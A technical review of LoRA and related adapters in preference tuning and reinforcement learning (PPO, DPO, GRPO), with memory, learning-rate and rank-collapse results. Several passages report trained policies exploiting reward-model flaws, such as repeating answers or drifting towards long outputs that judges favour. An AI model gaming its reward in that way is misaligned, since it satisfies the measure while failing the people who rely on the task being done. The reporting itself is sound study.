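r(x, y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + c(x)

where c depends on the prompt but not the answer. The reward-model loss uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so c cancels. Substituting the right-hand side for the reward gives the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(β [log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))])

Here π(y) is the probability of the whole answer, given the prompt. Training no longer needs a reward model or a value model, only the policy and the reference model, and the policy does not have to generate new answers. A program can compute the reference probabilities for the whole dataset beforehand and then discard the reference model.

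With a new adapter, B starts at zero, so the policy and reference policy agree and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, but not necessarily more likely than it was before. If β is 0.1 and the preferred answer falls to 37 percent of its original probability while the rejected one falls to 2 percent, the log ratios are about −1 and −4. The loss then falls to 0.55, even though both answers have become less likely. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* describes this as the usual pattern, with training mostly suppressing the rejected answers.

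DPO's other weakness is that it learns from a fixed collection of answers, often written by other models, whereas PPO keeps scoring the policy's latest answers. Using a fixed collection also saves compute. Even so, Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

### GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the sampling but removes the value model. It comes from *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The policy writes a group of G answers to the same prompt, and the program compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

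Â_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose the policy tries a mathematics problem four times and succeeds once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so the comparison provides no training signal.

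Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. A correct solution that contains a useless detour therefore earns credit for the detour as well, whereas PPO's value model at least tries to tell the two apart. The program uses these advantages in the same clipped objective as PPO and subtracts a KL penalty. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives a common estimate of the divergence for each token:

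π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

The estimate is zero when the policy and reference policy agree and positive otherwise. Putting it directly in the loss gives a biased estimate of the gradient of the true KL divergence.

GRPO can use a learned reward model or a verifiable reward, such as a check of the final answer to a mathematics problem. With a verifiable reward, the program needs no reward model either. The table shows memory for models of 7 billion parameters, under the same assumptions as before.

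| Method | Models needed | Full fine-tuning | One shared 16-bit base |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, value, reward, reference | 252 GB | 14 GB plus adapters |
| GRPO with a reward model | policy, reward, reference | 140 GB | 14 GB plus adapters |
| GRPO with a verifiable reward | policy, reference | 126 GB | 14 GB plus one adapter |
| DPO | policy, reference | 126 GB | 14 GB plus one adapter |

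When the models share a base, the choice of method hardly changes the memory needed for weights. It still affects the memory for activations and the running time, because PPO and GRPO have to generate text and GRPO needs several answers per prompt. Dropping the KL penalty also saves little memory, since the reference policy is the same model with its adapter switched off. It does save time, because the program no longer has to run the model again to get the reference probabilities.

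### Sun and colleagues' two-GPU experiment

Sun and colleagues started from AlpacaFarm, an open package for RLHF experiments with published checkpoints for each stage. They took its supervised model and reward model unchanged and used LoRA only for PPO. Their adapters had rank 8 and covered the four attention matrices in each layer, about 16.7 million trained parameters in total. They used two GPUs, one for the policy and value model and one for the reward model and reference policy. The second GPU was idle much of the time.

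They compared the resulting models with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions, using a pool of language models as judges. These were the win rates:

| Model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised model, before PPO | 37.0% |
| Public PPO checkpoint, full fine-tuning | 46.7% |
| PPO with LoRA and the same form of KL penalty | 47.5% |
| PPO with LoRA and no KL penalty | 48.2% |

Training took about ten hours. The team set the scaling constant α to 64. With α = 1, the default in Microsoft's original LoRA code, the win rate was about six points lower.

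The comparison with full fine-tuning has two weaknesses. First, the two models differ in more than the use of LoRA. Sun and colleagues had no machine with eight A100s to run full fine-tuning, so they used AlpacaFarm's checkpoint. It had been trained for the equivalent of 40 of their steps, while they scored their own models after 100, although more steps might not have helped because AlpacaFarm's developers had chosen their stopping point by win rate. Second, the gap of 0.8 points is small compared with the effect of changing the judges. AlpacaFarm's updated leaderboard gave the same public checkpoint 49.25 percent.

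The experiment does show that PPO with a rank-8 adapter works. The win rate rose by more than ten points over the supervised model.

### Google's comparison across six datasets

In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) ran the missing comparison on a larger scale, training both reward models and policies with full fine-tuning and with LoRA. They used three sizes of Google's text model PaLM 2, and used Google's Gemini Pro for questions about images. Their reinforcement learning algorithm was a version of REINFORCE with a value model, which is simpler than PPO but has the same four roles.

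Reward models trained with LoRA were about as accurate as fully fine-tuned ones. With the largest PaLM 2 in the study, LoRA reached 78.7 percent accuracy on pairs of answers compared for harmlessness, against 76.6 percent for full fine-tuning. It scored 82.2 against 83.2 on helpfulness, and 79.7 against 78.7 on summaries of Reddit posts. LoRA used 43 to 74 percent of the peak memory of full fine-tuning and trained up to 1.9 times as fast.

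For the policies, LoRA needed 74 to 80 percent as much memory as full fine-tuning. This saving is far smaller than the one Santacroce and colleagues estimated, from 220 GB to 68 GB in total. Both results depend on the software, the optimizer and the length of the texts, but Google measured memory use for both methods. LoRA also sped up training only modestly, by a factor of 1.05 to 1.3, because a policy takes about as long to write its answers whichever way it is trained.

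| Task, largest model tested | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| Helpful answers, win rate | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Reddit summaries, win rate | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Message summaries, win rate | 73.2% | 75.5% |
| Operating a phone interface | 81.6% | 86.4% |
| Questions about images, gain over SFT | 5.5 points | 3.9 points |

A larger PaLM 2 model judged all the tasks except the image questions. On 50 examples per task, it agreed with human raters 77 percent of the time about summaries and 91 percent about harmlessness, so differences of a point or two mean little. The choice of rank also favours LoRA slightly, because the 98.2 percent for harmlessness comes from the rank-1 adapter. The rank-16 adapter, which supplied the other four PaLM 2 figures, scored 96.4 percent on that task.

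LoRA and full fine-tuning were less evenly matched on the smallest PaLM 2. For Reddit summaries, full fine-tuning won 48.4 percent of comparisons with the baseline, and LoRA won only 31.7 percent. Sidahmed and colleagues write that LoRA fell "marginally short" at this size, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of nearly 17 points. On the other tasks the two methods were within three points of each other, but some of those scores are too poor to be informative. On the phone interface, for instance, both trained policies did worse than the SFT model.

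Part of the Reddit gap may come from the learning rate. The paper gives a single rate of 0.00001 for the policies on this task, but for the Reddit reward models, the researchers found that LoRA worked best with a rate ten times that of full fine-tuning. If they used the same rate for both kinds of policy, the LoRA policy may have learned too slowly. This explanation fits the middle-sized model less well, since LoRA won there by 79.5 percent to 77.7.

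### Does LoRA keep the policy close to the reference?

Sun and colleagues suggested that the result they got without a KL penalty was due to LoRA acting as a regulariser, which holds the model back from extreme solutions. Most of the weights cannot change, so perhaps the policy cannot drift far enough to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Some of their other measurements fit this idea. They asked the models for short biographies of 183 people and checked the individual claims. The claims were correct 39.7 percent of the time for the supervised model, 39.4 percent for the LoRA model, and 34.5 percent for the public PPO checkpoint. The public checkpoint wrote much longer biographies, with 37 claims each instead of 27, and longer texts leave more room for obscure details that a model gets wrong. The LoRA model may have been more accurate because it had moved less towards the long answers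 that the judges liked.

Even a rank-1 update can be very large, because rank limits how varied an update can be, not its size. When Sun and colleagues removed the KL penalty, the LoRA policy diverged from the reference about six times as much as it did under the standard penalty. When they rewarded divergence, the policy moved so far that the reward levelled off or fell. Santacroce and colleagues also saw LoRA policies exploit a reward model. In their experiment on StackExchange questions, the policies often learned to repeat their answers, and repeated attempts to train ordinary LoRA with PPO had the same problem.

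Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, tested the claim directly. They used GRPO to train Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, with ranks from 4 to 128. The policies diverged about ten times as far from the reference model at rank 64 and above as at rank 16 and below. Dropping the KL penalty barely changed accuracy on two mathematics tests. Scores on a third test, of graduate-level science questions, varied by up to ten points between ranks, with no clear pattern. Going by the published running times, dropping the penalty saved about 5 to 11 percent on average.

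They also ran the control that Sun and colleagues lacked the resources to run, though with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma and GRPO instead of PPO. Under full fine-tuning, the reward ended at 3.0 with the KL penalty but collapsed to zero without it. With a rank-16 adapter, it ended just under 4.0 with or without the penalty. The adapter reduced KL divergence much more than the penalty did.

This is the best evidence for the hypothesis so far, but it is confounded by the learning rate, which the team fixed at 0.000005 along with the other hyperparameters. Developers usually give LoRA a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so the LoRA runs probably took comparatively small steps. Full fine-tuning might also have stayed stable at a lower rate, and LoRA might have collapsed at a higher one. The team also ran each configuration only once, for 300 steps.

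The paper's mathematical argument does not settle the matter. Rottman and colleagues derive an upper limit on the divergence that rises with the rank, but a higher limit allows more drift without implying that it will happen. They derive the limit for a one-layer network trained with plain gradient descent, and they assume that both A and B start with random entries, although B normally starts at zero. They present the result as an intuition and recommend tests with larger models and longer training.

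Sidahmed and colleagues list overfitting and exploiting the reward as risks of parameter-efficient methods, which is close to the opposite view. For now, a developer with a small adapter and a short run can reasonably try training without the KL penalty, while monitoring the divergence and reading sample outputs. Dropping the penalty from a long run with an imperfect reward model would be much harder to justify.

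### Preference tuning with adapters in 2026

As of 2026, preference tuning with an adapter takes very little code. Hugging Face's basic DPO example uses a small Qwen model and a public dataset of preference pairs, and adding an adapter takes one more setting. Hugging Face suggests a learning rate of about 0.00001 for adapters and also supports quantized base models. Unsloth, which makes software for faster fine-tuning, publishes a DPO recipe with a 4-bit model and a rank-64 adapter.

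For methods that sample new answers, developers usually pair the training program with a separate engine that generates text quickly, and this engine needs the latest policy after every update. With full fine-tuning, the training program has to send all the weights, which take up 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. With LoRA, it sends only the adapter, which takes up about 17 MB at rank 8 on the four attention matrices of the smallest LLaMA. The open reinforcement learning package verl supports this arrangement, and its *RL(HF) algorithms with LoRA Support* suggests ranks from 8 to 64 on all the linear layers.

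PPO has become less prominent in this software. *Transformers Reinforcement Learning*, from the makers of the text generator vLLM, introduces Hugging Face's package and lists supervised fine-tuning, GRPO, DPO and reward modelling, but not PPO. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* does describe a way to run all of PPO from one base model with several adapters, but labels it experimental. Manuals are poor evidence of how many developers use each method, though, since they only record which methods a package supports.

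Researchers still run PPO with LoRA. In *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models*, Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral this way on 2,000 medical prompts. The run used rank-16 adapters and took two to three hours on one rented A100.

Mishra and colleagues computed their reward with a short formula instead of human preferences. It gave up to 1 point for length, with the full point at 50 words, and up to 1 point for the share of different words. It added 0.3 for a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, and subtracted 0.3 from answers of fewer than five words. The model learned to write longer explanations with more sentences. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the formula ignores medical correctness, so a fluent but dangerous answer would score as high as a sound one of the same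 length and variety.

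## When a low-rank update matches full fine-tuning

In Google's RLHF experiments, LoRA mostly matched full fine-tuning. Comparisons on other kinds of training have produced conflicting results, ranging from no difference to adapters that scored half as well. Differences between the tasks explain some of the conflict, and much of the rest comes from how each team chose its learning rates and what it measured.

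### Learning less and forgetting less

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Dan Biderman and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on code and mathematics. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Adapters of rank 16 and 64 fell short of full fine-tuning in both continued pretraining and instruction tuning, and rank 256 closed the gap only in instruction tuning. The LoRA models kept more of the base model's existing abilities than the fully fine-tuned models did.

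Some earlier claims of parity did not hold under stricter evaluation. In 2022, Chen and colleagues pointed out that researchers had often chosen the best checkpoint using the same data they reported its score on, which inflates the score. When Chen's team used separate data for choosing and reporting, and trained with each method 10 to 20 times, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples.

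Two models with equal scores can also differ in the structure of their weights. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a ranked list of components. Each component links one direction in the input to one direction in the output, with a strength given by its singular value. Suppose the strongest links in a base matrix have strengths of 20, 15 and 12 (invented figures). After full fine-tuning, the list looks much the same. After LoRA, it might run 20, 16, 15, 12, where the link of strength 16 is unlike any of the strongest links in the base matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues call such links intruder dimensions. Hu and colleagues may have seen something similar in GPT-3, where an adapter acted strongly in directions that were weak in the original matrix.

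The researchers tested the effect of the intruder dimensions by reducing their singular values after training. The model became clearly better at predicting the kind of text it had seen in pretraining and lost very little on the new task. So most of the forgetting under LoRA, which is less overall than under full fine-tuning, comes from a few identifiable directions. Fine-tuning the same model several times in a row adds more of these directions, and the LoRA models tended to perform worse in that setting. A developer who chooses LoRA because it forgets less therefore has reason to check whether that still holds after the third or fourth round.

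### Ranks from 1 to 512

The broadest evidence that low-rank updates can match full fine-tuning comes from Thinking Machines. Its researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one pass over two public datasets: Tulu 3 (instructions with answers) and OpenThoughts 3 (long worked solutions). They tried ranks from 1 to 512, with a range of learning rates for each rank and for full fine-tuning. They measured log loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the correct next token.

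High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning improved along nearly the same curve when each used its best learning rate. Lower-rank adapters followed that curve at first, then kept improving, but more slowly. The lower the rank, the sooner they fell behind. On a 1-billion-parameter model, high-rank LoRA beat full fine-tuning on one dataset and lost on the other. The researchers suggest that this could be random variation, but they report no repeat runs to check.

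They attribute the slowdown to a shortage of capacity. Earlier experiments by other researchers on artificial datasets suggested that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter. A language model's loss on typical training text is around 1 bit per token, which gives a rough upper limit on the information in a dataset. For example, 50,000 examples of 400 tokens contain at most about 20 million bits, which would take 10 million parameters to store. An adapter on all the matrices of the 8-billion-parameter Llama has nearly 3 million parameters per rank, so rank 4 would be enough.

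This is only a rough guide. A model can learn from its training examples without memorising them, so the estimate is too high in that respect. But the figure of 2 bits describes very long training, and a network takes in much less in one pass. Thinking Machines treats how much capacity supervised learning needs as an open question.

Raising the rank does not always close the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. When the researchers trained on 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts 3, increasing the batch size, the number of examples used for each update, raised LoRA's loss faster than that of full fine-tuning. The gap was the same at every rank, so they suspect that a product of two matrices is harder to train with large batches. Both methods did best with small batches, so the problem matters less in practice.

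### Which layers, and how fast

Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, and many developers followed their example. But each layer of a language model also has a feed-forward part, usually called the MLP, which contains most of the weights. Thinking Machines compared adapters of nearly equal size on the two parts of an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The attention adapter had rank 256 and 250 million parameters, and the MLP adapter had rank 128 and 240 million. The MLP adapter learned considerably better, and adding attention adapters to it brought no gain. Dettmers and colleagues had found a small extra benefit from adapting both parts, so adapting both is the safe choice.

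A theoretical argument supports this. Early in fine-tuning, the layers with the most parameters most influence how training on one example changes the model's predictions for others. LoRA therefore starts out behaving much like full fine-tuning if those layers have adapters, and otherwise learns more slowly, even on a tiny dataset.

The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The researchers tested 14 Llama and Qwen models and fitted a multiplier of 9.8, though it seemed to be closer to 15 for runs of under about 100 steps. They do not know what explains the ratio. A simple calculation from the LoRA formula predicts a ratio of the model's width divided by 2α, which is 64 for a width of 4,096 and α = 32. This predicted ratio grows with the model's width, but the measured ratio did not.

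A comparison that uses the same learning rate for both methods puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. Even a team that keeps the ten-to-one ratio between the rates can still choose bad values for both.

### A safety classifier at two learning rates

Alderete and colleagues trained two small models, each with about 400 million parameters, to label prompts as safe or unsafe, using 29,095 examples from the public dataset Aegis 2.0. One was an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once, and the other was a decoder, which reads from left to right like most language models. The adapters had rank 16 and covered every linear layer. The researchers trained most versions 15 times with different random seeds, and decided in advance to count a gap reliably smaller than 2 points in balanced accuracy as equivalence. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on safe prompts and on unsafe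 ones.

The first runs used conventional learning rates, 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned encoder scored 84.6 percent and the LoRA version 82.6. On the decoder, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2.8 points with a separate classification layer, and by 2.7 when the model wrote the label as a word.

They then tried six learning rates for each method on the encoder, with five runs per rate, and scored them on separate data. Each method did best at a quarter of its original rate, so the tenfold ratio between the two rates had been right, but both rates had been too high. At the original rates, LoRA scored 3.4 points below its best, and full fine-tuning only 0.2 points below. At five times the original rates, LoRA fell to 68.0 percent and full fine-tuning to 83.2 percent.

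With the better rates and 15 new runs each, LoRA scored 84.4 percent and full fine-tuning 84.1, well within the 2-point margin. LoRA's results also became more consistent. In the first round, three of its 15 runs had scored between 77.7 and 80.7 percent, so a team that trained each method once could have reported a gap of nearly seven points.

LoRA's sensitivity may partly come from an unusual scaling factor. Alderete and colleagues divided α by the square root of the rank instead of the rank, which gave a factor of 16 instead of 4. A larger factor acts much like a higher learning rate. They also searched for better learning rates only on the encoder, so we don't know whether the decoder's gap would close in the same way.

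Training the decoder to write a one-sentence reason after its label did close the gap. LoRA gained 4.0 points and full fine-tuning 1.3, and both ended at about 82.7 percent over nine runs each. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because writing a sentence seems to require more of a small adapter than choosing one of two labels. Training with a sentence of the same length but no relevant content did not help. The adapter evidently had enough capacity but needed a more informative training signal.

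The finding that the two methods perform equally well applies to prompts like those in the training data. At the original learning rates, the gap was wider on unfamiliar prompts. On a set of artificial jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into misbehaving, the fully fine-tuned encoder scored 69.6 percent and the LoRA encoder scored 63.8 percent. On harmless prompts that look dangerous, the fully fine-tuned encoder raised false alarms 27.1 percent of the time, compared with 37.9 percent for the LoRA encoder.

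### Following a procedure

*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent failure of LoRA. The researchers wanted small models to conduct conversations that follow a flowchart. In an insurance claim, for example, the agent must collect documents, check that they are complete and decide whether the policy covers the loss. The insurance flowchart had 55 steps, and the travel and Zoom support flowcharts had 14 each.

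Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote between 1,912 and 6,264 training conversations per procedure by following paths through the flowchart. The trained models saw only the dialogue and had to pick up the procedure from it. Claude then played the customer in 200 test conversations per model and scored each one from 1 to 5. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored the same conversations as a check. These are the scores for carrying out the procedure correctly:

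| Procedure and model size | Judge | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel, 3 billion | Claude | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Travel, 3 billion | GPT-4.1 | 3.64 | 3.10 | 4.32 |
| Zoom support, 8 billion | Claude | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Zoom support, 8 billion | GPT-4.1 | 4.34 | 4.43 | 4.56 |
| Insurance, 8 billion | Claude | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |
| Insurance, 8 billion | GPT-4.1 | 3.15 | 3.33 | 4.17 |

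The LoRA models could hold a conversation, and on the travel task they brought at least 95 percent of conversations to some kind of end, but they did so by skipping decisions or leaving out information the customer needed to give.

To find the cause, Dennis and colleagues subtracted the base model's weights from those of the fully fine-tuned model. The changes were spread over many directions, with an average effective rank between 761 and 1,026 in the three domains. Even the best rank-128 approximation would capture only 43 to 51 percent of the change, measured by the sum of its squared entries. They conclude that LoRA could not have matched full fine-tuning at any learning rate.

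LoRA can match full fine-tuning without reproducing its update, because many different updates can lead to the same behaviour. Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning made high-rank changes, and that accounting for 90 percent of them took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. Yet their rank-256 adapters matched full fine-tuning on instruction data.

The learning rate could still explain why rank 128 did worse than rank 32 on the travel task. Dennis and colleagues used a single rate of 0.0002 for LoRA and set α to twice the rank, so the scaling factor was 2 at every rank. When that factor doesn't shrink as the rank grows, larger adapters start out changing the model faster. This explanation fits the other two procedures less well, since rank 128 did slightly better than rank 32 on them.

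The choice of checkpoint is a further problem. On the travel task, LoRA's loss on unseen conversations was lowest after three passes over the data and then rose, a sign of overfitting. Dennis and colleagues kept the fully fine-tuned checkpoint with the lowest loss, but they list the travel adapters as trained for 20 passes and don't mention selecting their checkpoints this way. They also report no repeat training runs. Testing each model on 200 conversations measures how much results vary between conversations, but not how much they would vary if the model were trained with another seed.

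Even so, the experiment shows a weakness in the evidence for parity. LoRA reached a lower loss than full fine-tuning on unseen travel conversations, 0.81 against 0.89, but followed the procedure less well. Most tokens in such a conversation are easy to predict from the preceding sentence. Only a few depend on whether the agent should ask for a date or confirm the booking, and these hardly affect the average loss. Thinking Machines based its supervised results on log loss, so they do not rule out a similar gap in following procedures.

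With a different judge, full fine-tuning still scores about a point higher than LoRA in the insurance comparison. Until someone repeats the comparison with tuned learning rates, a developer who needs a model to follow a long procedure should test LoRA on whole conversations before relying on it.

### How many bits a reward carries

In reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, the model writes its own answers, and the only outside information it receives is whether each one is correct. Thinking Machines argues that this leaves very little for an adapter to store.

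For one answer, the policy gradient is

G = S × Adv

where S is the direction that would make the answer more likely, and Adv is the advantage, which depends on the reward. The program can calculate S from the model and the answer alone. Everything that G reveals about which answers earn a reward must therefore come from Adv:

I(G; R) ≤ H(Adv)

In reinforcement learning, the information an update carries about the reward function R, given the training so far, is at most the entropy of the advantage, which measures how unpredictable the advantage is. If answers are graded only as right or wrong, each one supplies at most about 1 bit, however long it is. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, every token of an example can carry information.

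Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers to each. Each answer supplied at most one bit of information, so the whole run supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama has about 3 million parameters, nearly ten times the number of bits. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on 5.3 million answers, and Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce that result too.

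The true amount of information is usually smaller than the limit. A verdict on one answer carries 0.47 bits on average if the model solves the problem 10 percent of the time, and none if it never solves it.

The argument shows that a rank-1 adapter can store the information in the rewards, but not that a rank-1 change can produce the desired behaviour or that training will find it. One bit can be enough to choose between two strategies, but carrying out the better one might require extensive changes to the weights. The argument works best when the base model can already solve some of the problems and only needs to do so more often. It also applies only to policy-gradient methods with one reward per answer. An algorithm that learned to predict its environment could extract far more information from each attempt.

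The experiments agreed with the prediction. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on the harder MATH. They chose Llama rather than Qwen because Alibaba had pretrained Qwen on data that improved its mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds. LoRA at rank 1 reached the same best accuracy as full fine-tuning, within noise, and LoRA worked over a wider range of learning rates. In a larger experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, LoRA at several ranks and full fine-tuning had almost identical learning curves. All the trained models learned to write longer answers in which they checked their work and abandoned bad approaches. The team limited these answers to 8,192 tokens, so the test does not cover the much longer reasoning of some current models.

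Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) had already shown in *Tina* how cheap this kind of training could be. They used LoRA and reinforcement learning on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their best version solved 43.3 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and cost about $9 to train and test. It was competitive with models that other teams had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning. Those teams used their own training recipes, so the comparison is better evidence about cost than about how much performance LoRA loses relative to full fine-tuning.

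### Thirteen parameters

If the rewards contain so little information, even a rank-1 adapter may be far larger than necessary. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested this with a method called TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W and contain only its strongest components, two in the main experiments. Each P is a small, fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only v₁ to vᵤ, the coefficients used to mix the random matrices. Many weight matrices can share the same coefficients, so the entire model can have as few as one trained parameter.

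Morris and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K with GRPO. They tried seven learning rates for each update size and averaged the results over three seeds. Training 13 parameters, which fit into 26 bytes, raised accuracy from 76 to 91 percent, and training 120 raised it to 95 percent. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83 and 84 percent at the same two sizes, and needed at least a million parameters to perform at its best.

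They argue that a worked solution contains many details irrelevant to getting the answer right, and that supervised training makes the model fit all of them. In reinforcement learning, those details vary between attempts and cancel out, while whatever leads to correct answers keeps earning a reward.

They also trained the model on harder problems and tested it on GSM8K and five other sets:

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | Average of six tests |
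|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 55.2% |

The untrained model scores 88.2 percent on GSM8K in this table, but 76 percent in the headline experiment. Morris and colleagues took the table's first and last rows from another team's paper, and they do not explain the difference. If a change of prompt or scoring can add 12 points without any training, then training the 13 parameters may have mostly taught the model how to present an answer. The gains on the harder tests are more convincing. Training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the average improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 196 produced 87 percent.

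Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, perhaps by encouraging longer answers. The headline run supports them in one respect, because it produced up to 90,000 right-or-wrong verdicts but the resulting change to the model fits into 208 bits. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five parameters. Qwen may have been pretrained on similar problems, so its results are a poor guide to how small an update can teach a model something new.

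Very small updates also have a theoretical use. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to bound how much worse a trained model can do on new problems than on its training problems. The fewer bits it takes to write down the update, the tighter the bound.

### Other adapters, one learning rate

*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results for both LoRA and very small updates. The paper compares more than a dozen methods for training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, which DeepSeek had made from Qwen, on about 17,400 mathematics problems. Full fine-tuning averaged 44.9 percent, LoRA at rank 32 averaged 42.5, and DoRA averaged 46.6. The paper also reports that rank-1 adapters severely limited what the model could learn.

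The averages do not match the plain mean of the six test scores listed beside them, which is 38.8 percent for full fine-tuning, 36.6 for LoRA and 40.6 for DoRA. The methods rank the same either way, but the model before fine-tuning also has a mean of 36.6, so LoRA brought no improvement by this measure.

That result would be odd if LoRA lacked the capacity to learn the material, because much smaller adapters learned similar material in other experiments. The main comparison used a learning rate of 0.00001 for every method. Full fine-tuning usually needs a much lower rate than LoRA, so a shared rate can't suit both. Yin and colleagues varied the rate and the rank in separate tests and say that their conclusions held. But the ranking of methods whose scores differ by a few points still depends on the main table, which used the shared rate.

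Yin and colleagues also tested PiSSA, a LoRA variant that begins training with the strongest components of W in the adapter. It scored 0.2 percent, too low for small differences in tuning to explain. They attribute this to a conflict between those components and the directions in which reinforcement learning naturally moves the weights. But TinyLoRA also works entirely within the strongest components, and it trained successfully, so the choice of directions can't be the whole reason.

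### Accuracy that collapses as the rank rises

In supervised fine-tuning, a rank that is too high usually wastes memory and does little other harm. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found a recipe for reinforcement learning in which it ruined the model. They trained the base version of Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 5,399 of the hardest problems in a mathematics dataset called DeepMath. Accuracy depended on the rank as follows:

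| Rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 79.3% | 78.1% | 76.2% | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

They call this rank collapse. Full fine-tuning reached 77.3 percent with the same seed, so the low-rank results agree with Thinking Machines and contradict the claim that rank 1 is too small. A lack of capacity did not cause the failure at rank 128, since that adapter had 348 million parameters and the successful rank-1 adapter had 2.7 million.

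Larger batches gave worse results. When Kazakov and Javat doubled the batch size from 64 to 128 sampled answers, the score at rank 64 fell to 8.7 percent, while the score at rank 8 fell only to 64.0 percent. They made a single pass over the data, so doubling the batch size also halved the number of updates, from 674 to 337. Sampling 16 answers per problem instead of 8 raised the score at rank 256 to only 6.6 percent.

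Thinking Machines had trained the same base model at rank 128 without collapse. It searched for the best learning rate at each rank, whereas Kazakov and Javat used the same rate for every rank, with a schedule that first raised it and then lowered it. When they tried a constant rate, as Thinking Machines had, every method collapsed at a batch size of 64. Their training setup may therefore have already been so close to unstable that raising the rank made it collapse. They accept that tuning each rank separately could move the point of collapse.

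Most of the sweep used one seed. A second seed gave nearly the same results at ranks 64 and 256, with rank 64 scoring 73.8 percent at the smallest batch size and 8.6 percent at the next. The collapse is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although its exact boundary is less certain. Smaller differences mean very little. With the first seed, DoRA scored 84.0 percent and seemed to beat full fine-tuning by almost seven points, but over three seeds DoRA averaged 74.4 percent and full fine-tuning 73.2 percent. Individual runs typically differed from those averages by 8 to 11 points.

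The result may also be specific to Qwen. Trained with the same recipe, an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored at most 2.7 percent with LoRA, and Apertus, an independently developed model of the same size, scored at most 2.3 percent. More elaborate adapters scored barely higher, so these models hardly learned to solve the problems at any rank. On a set of logic puzzles, Qwen3 scored 11.8 percent with a rank-8 adapter and 19.1 percent with full fine-tuning, but the researchers trained each version only once.

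### Where parity holds

For supervised fine-tuning, there is good evidence that LoRA matches full fine-tuning when the adapter covers all the large matrices, the dataset is small enough for the adapter's rank, and the developer has tuned the learning rate for LoRA itself. Alderete and colleagues established this with repeated runs for one small encoder, and Thinking Machines found it across a wider range of models by measuring loss. Nobody has shown that LoRA matches full fine-tuning for continued pretraining on large amounts of text at the usual ranks. It is also doubtful that it does so for long training procedures or for models that go through several rounds of fine-tuning.

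In reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, low-rank updates have matched full fine-tuning on mathematics, mostly with models of 8 billion parameters or fewer that could already solve some of the problems. The single run on logic puzzles gives some reason to doubt that this result extends to other subjects.

If a LoRA run performs poorly, a developer should therefore try a few other learning rates before concluding that the adapter is too small. Raising the rank is a sensible next step in supervised training on a large dataset. In reinforcement learning, a higher rank is rarely necessary, and with an untuned recipe it can make the model fail altogether.

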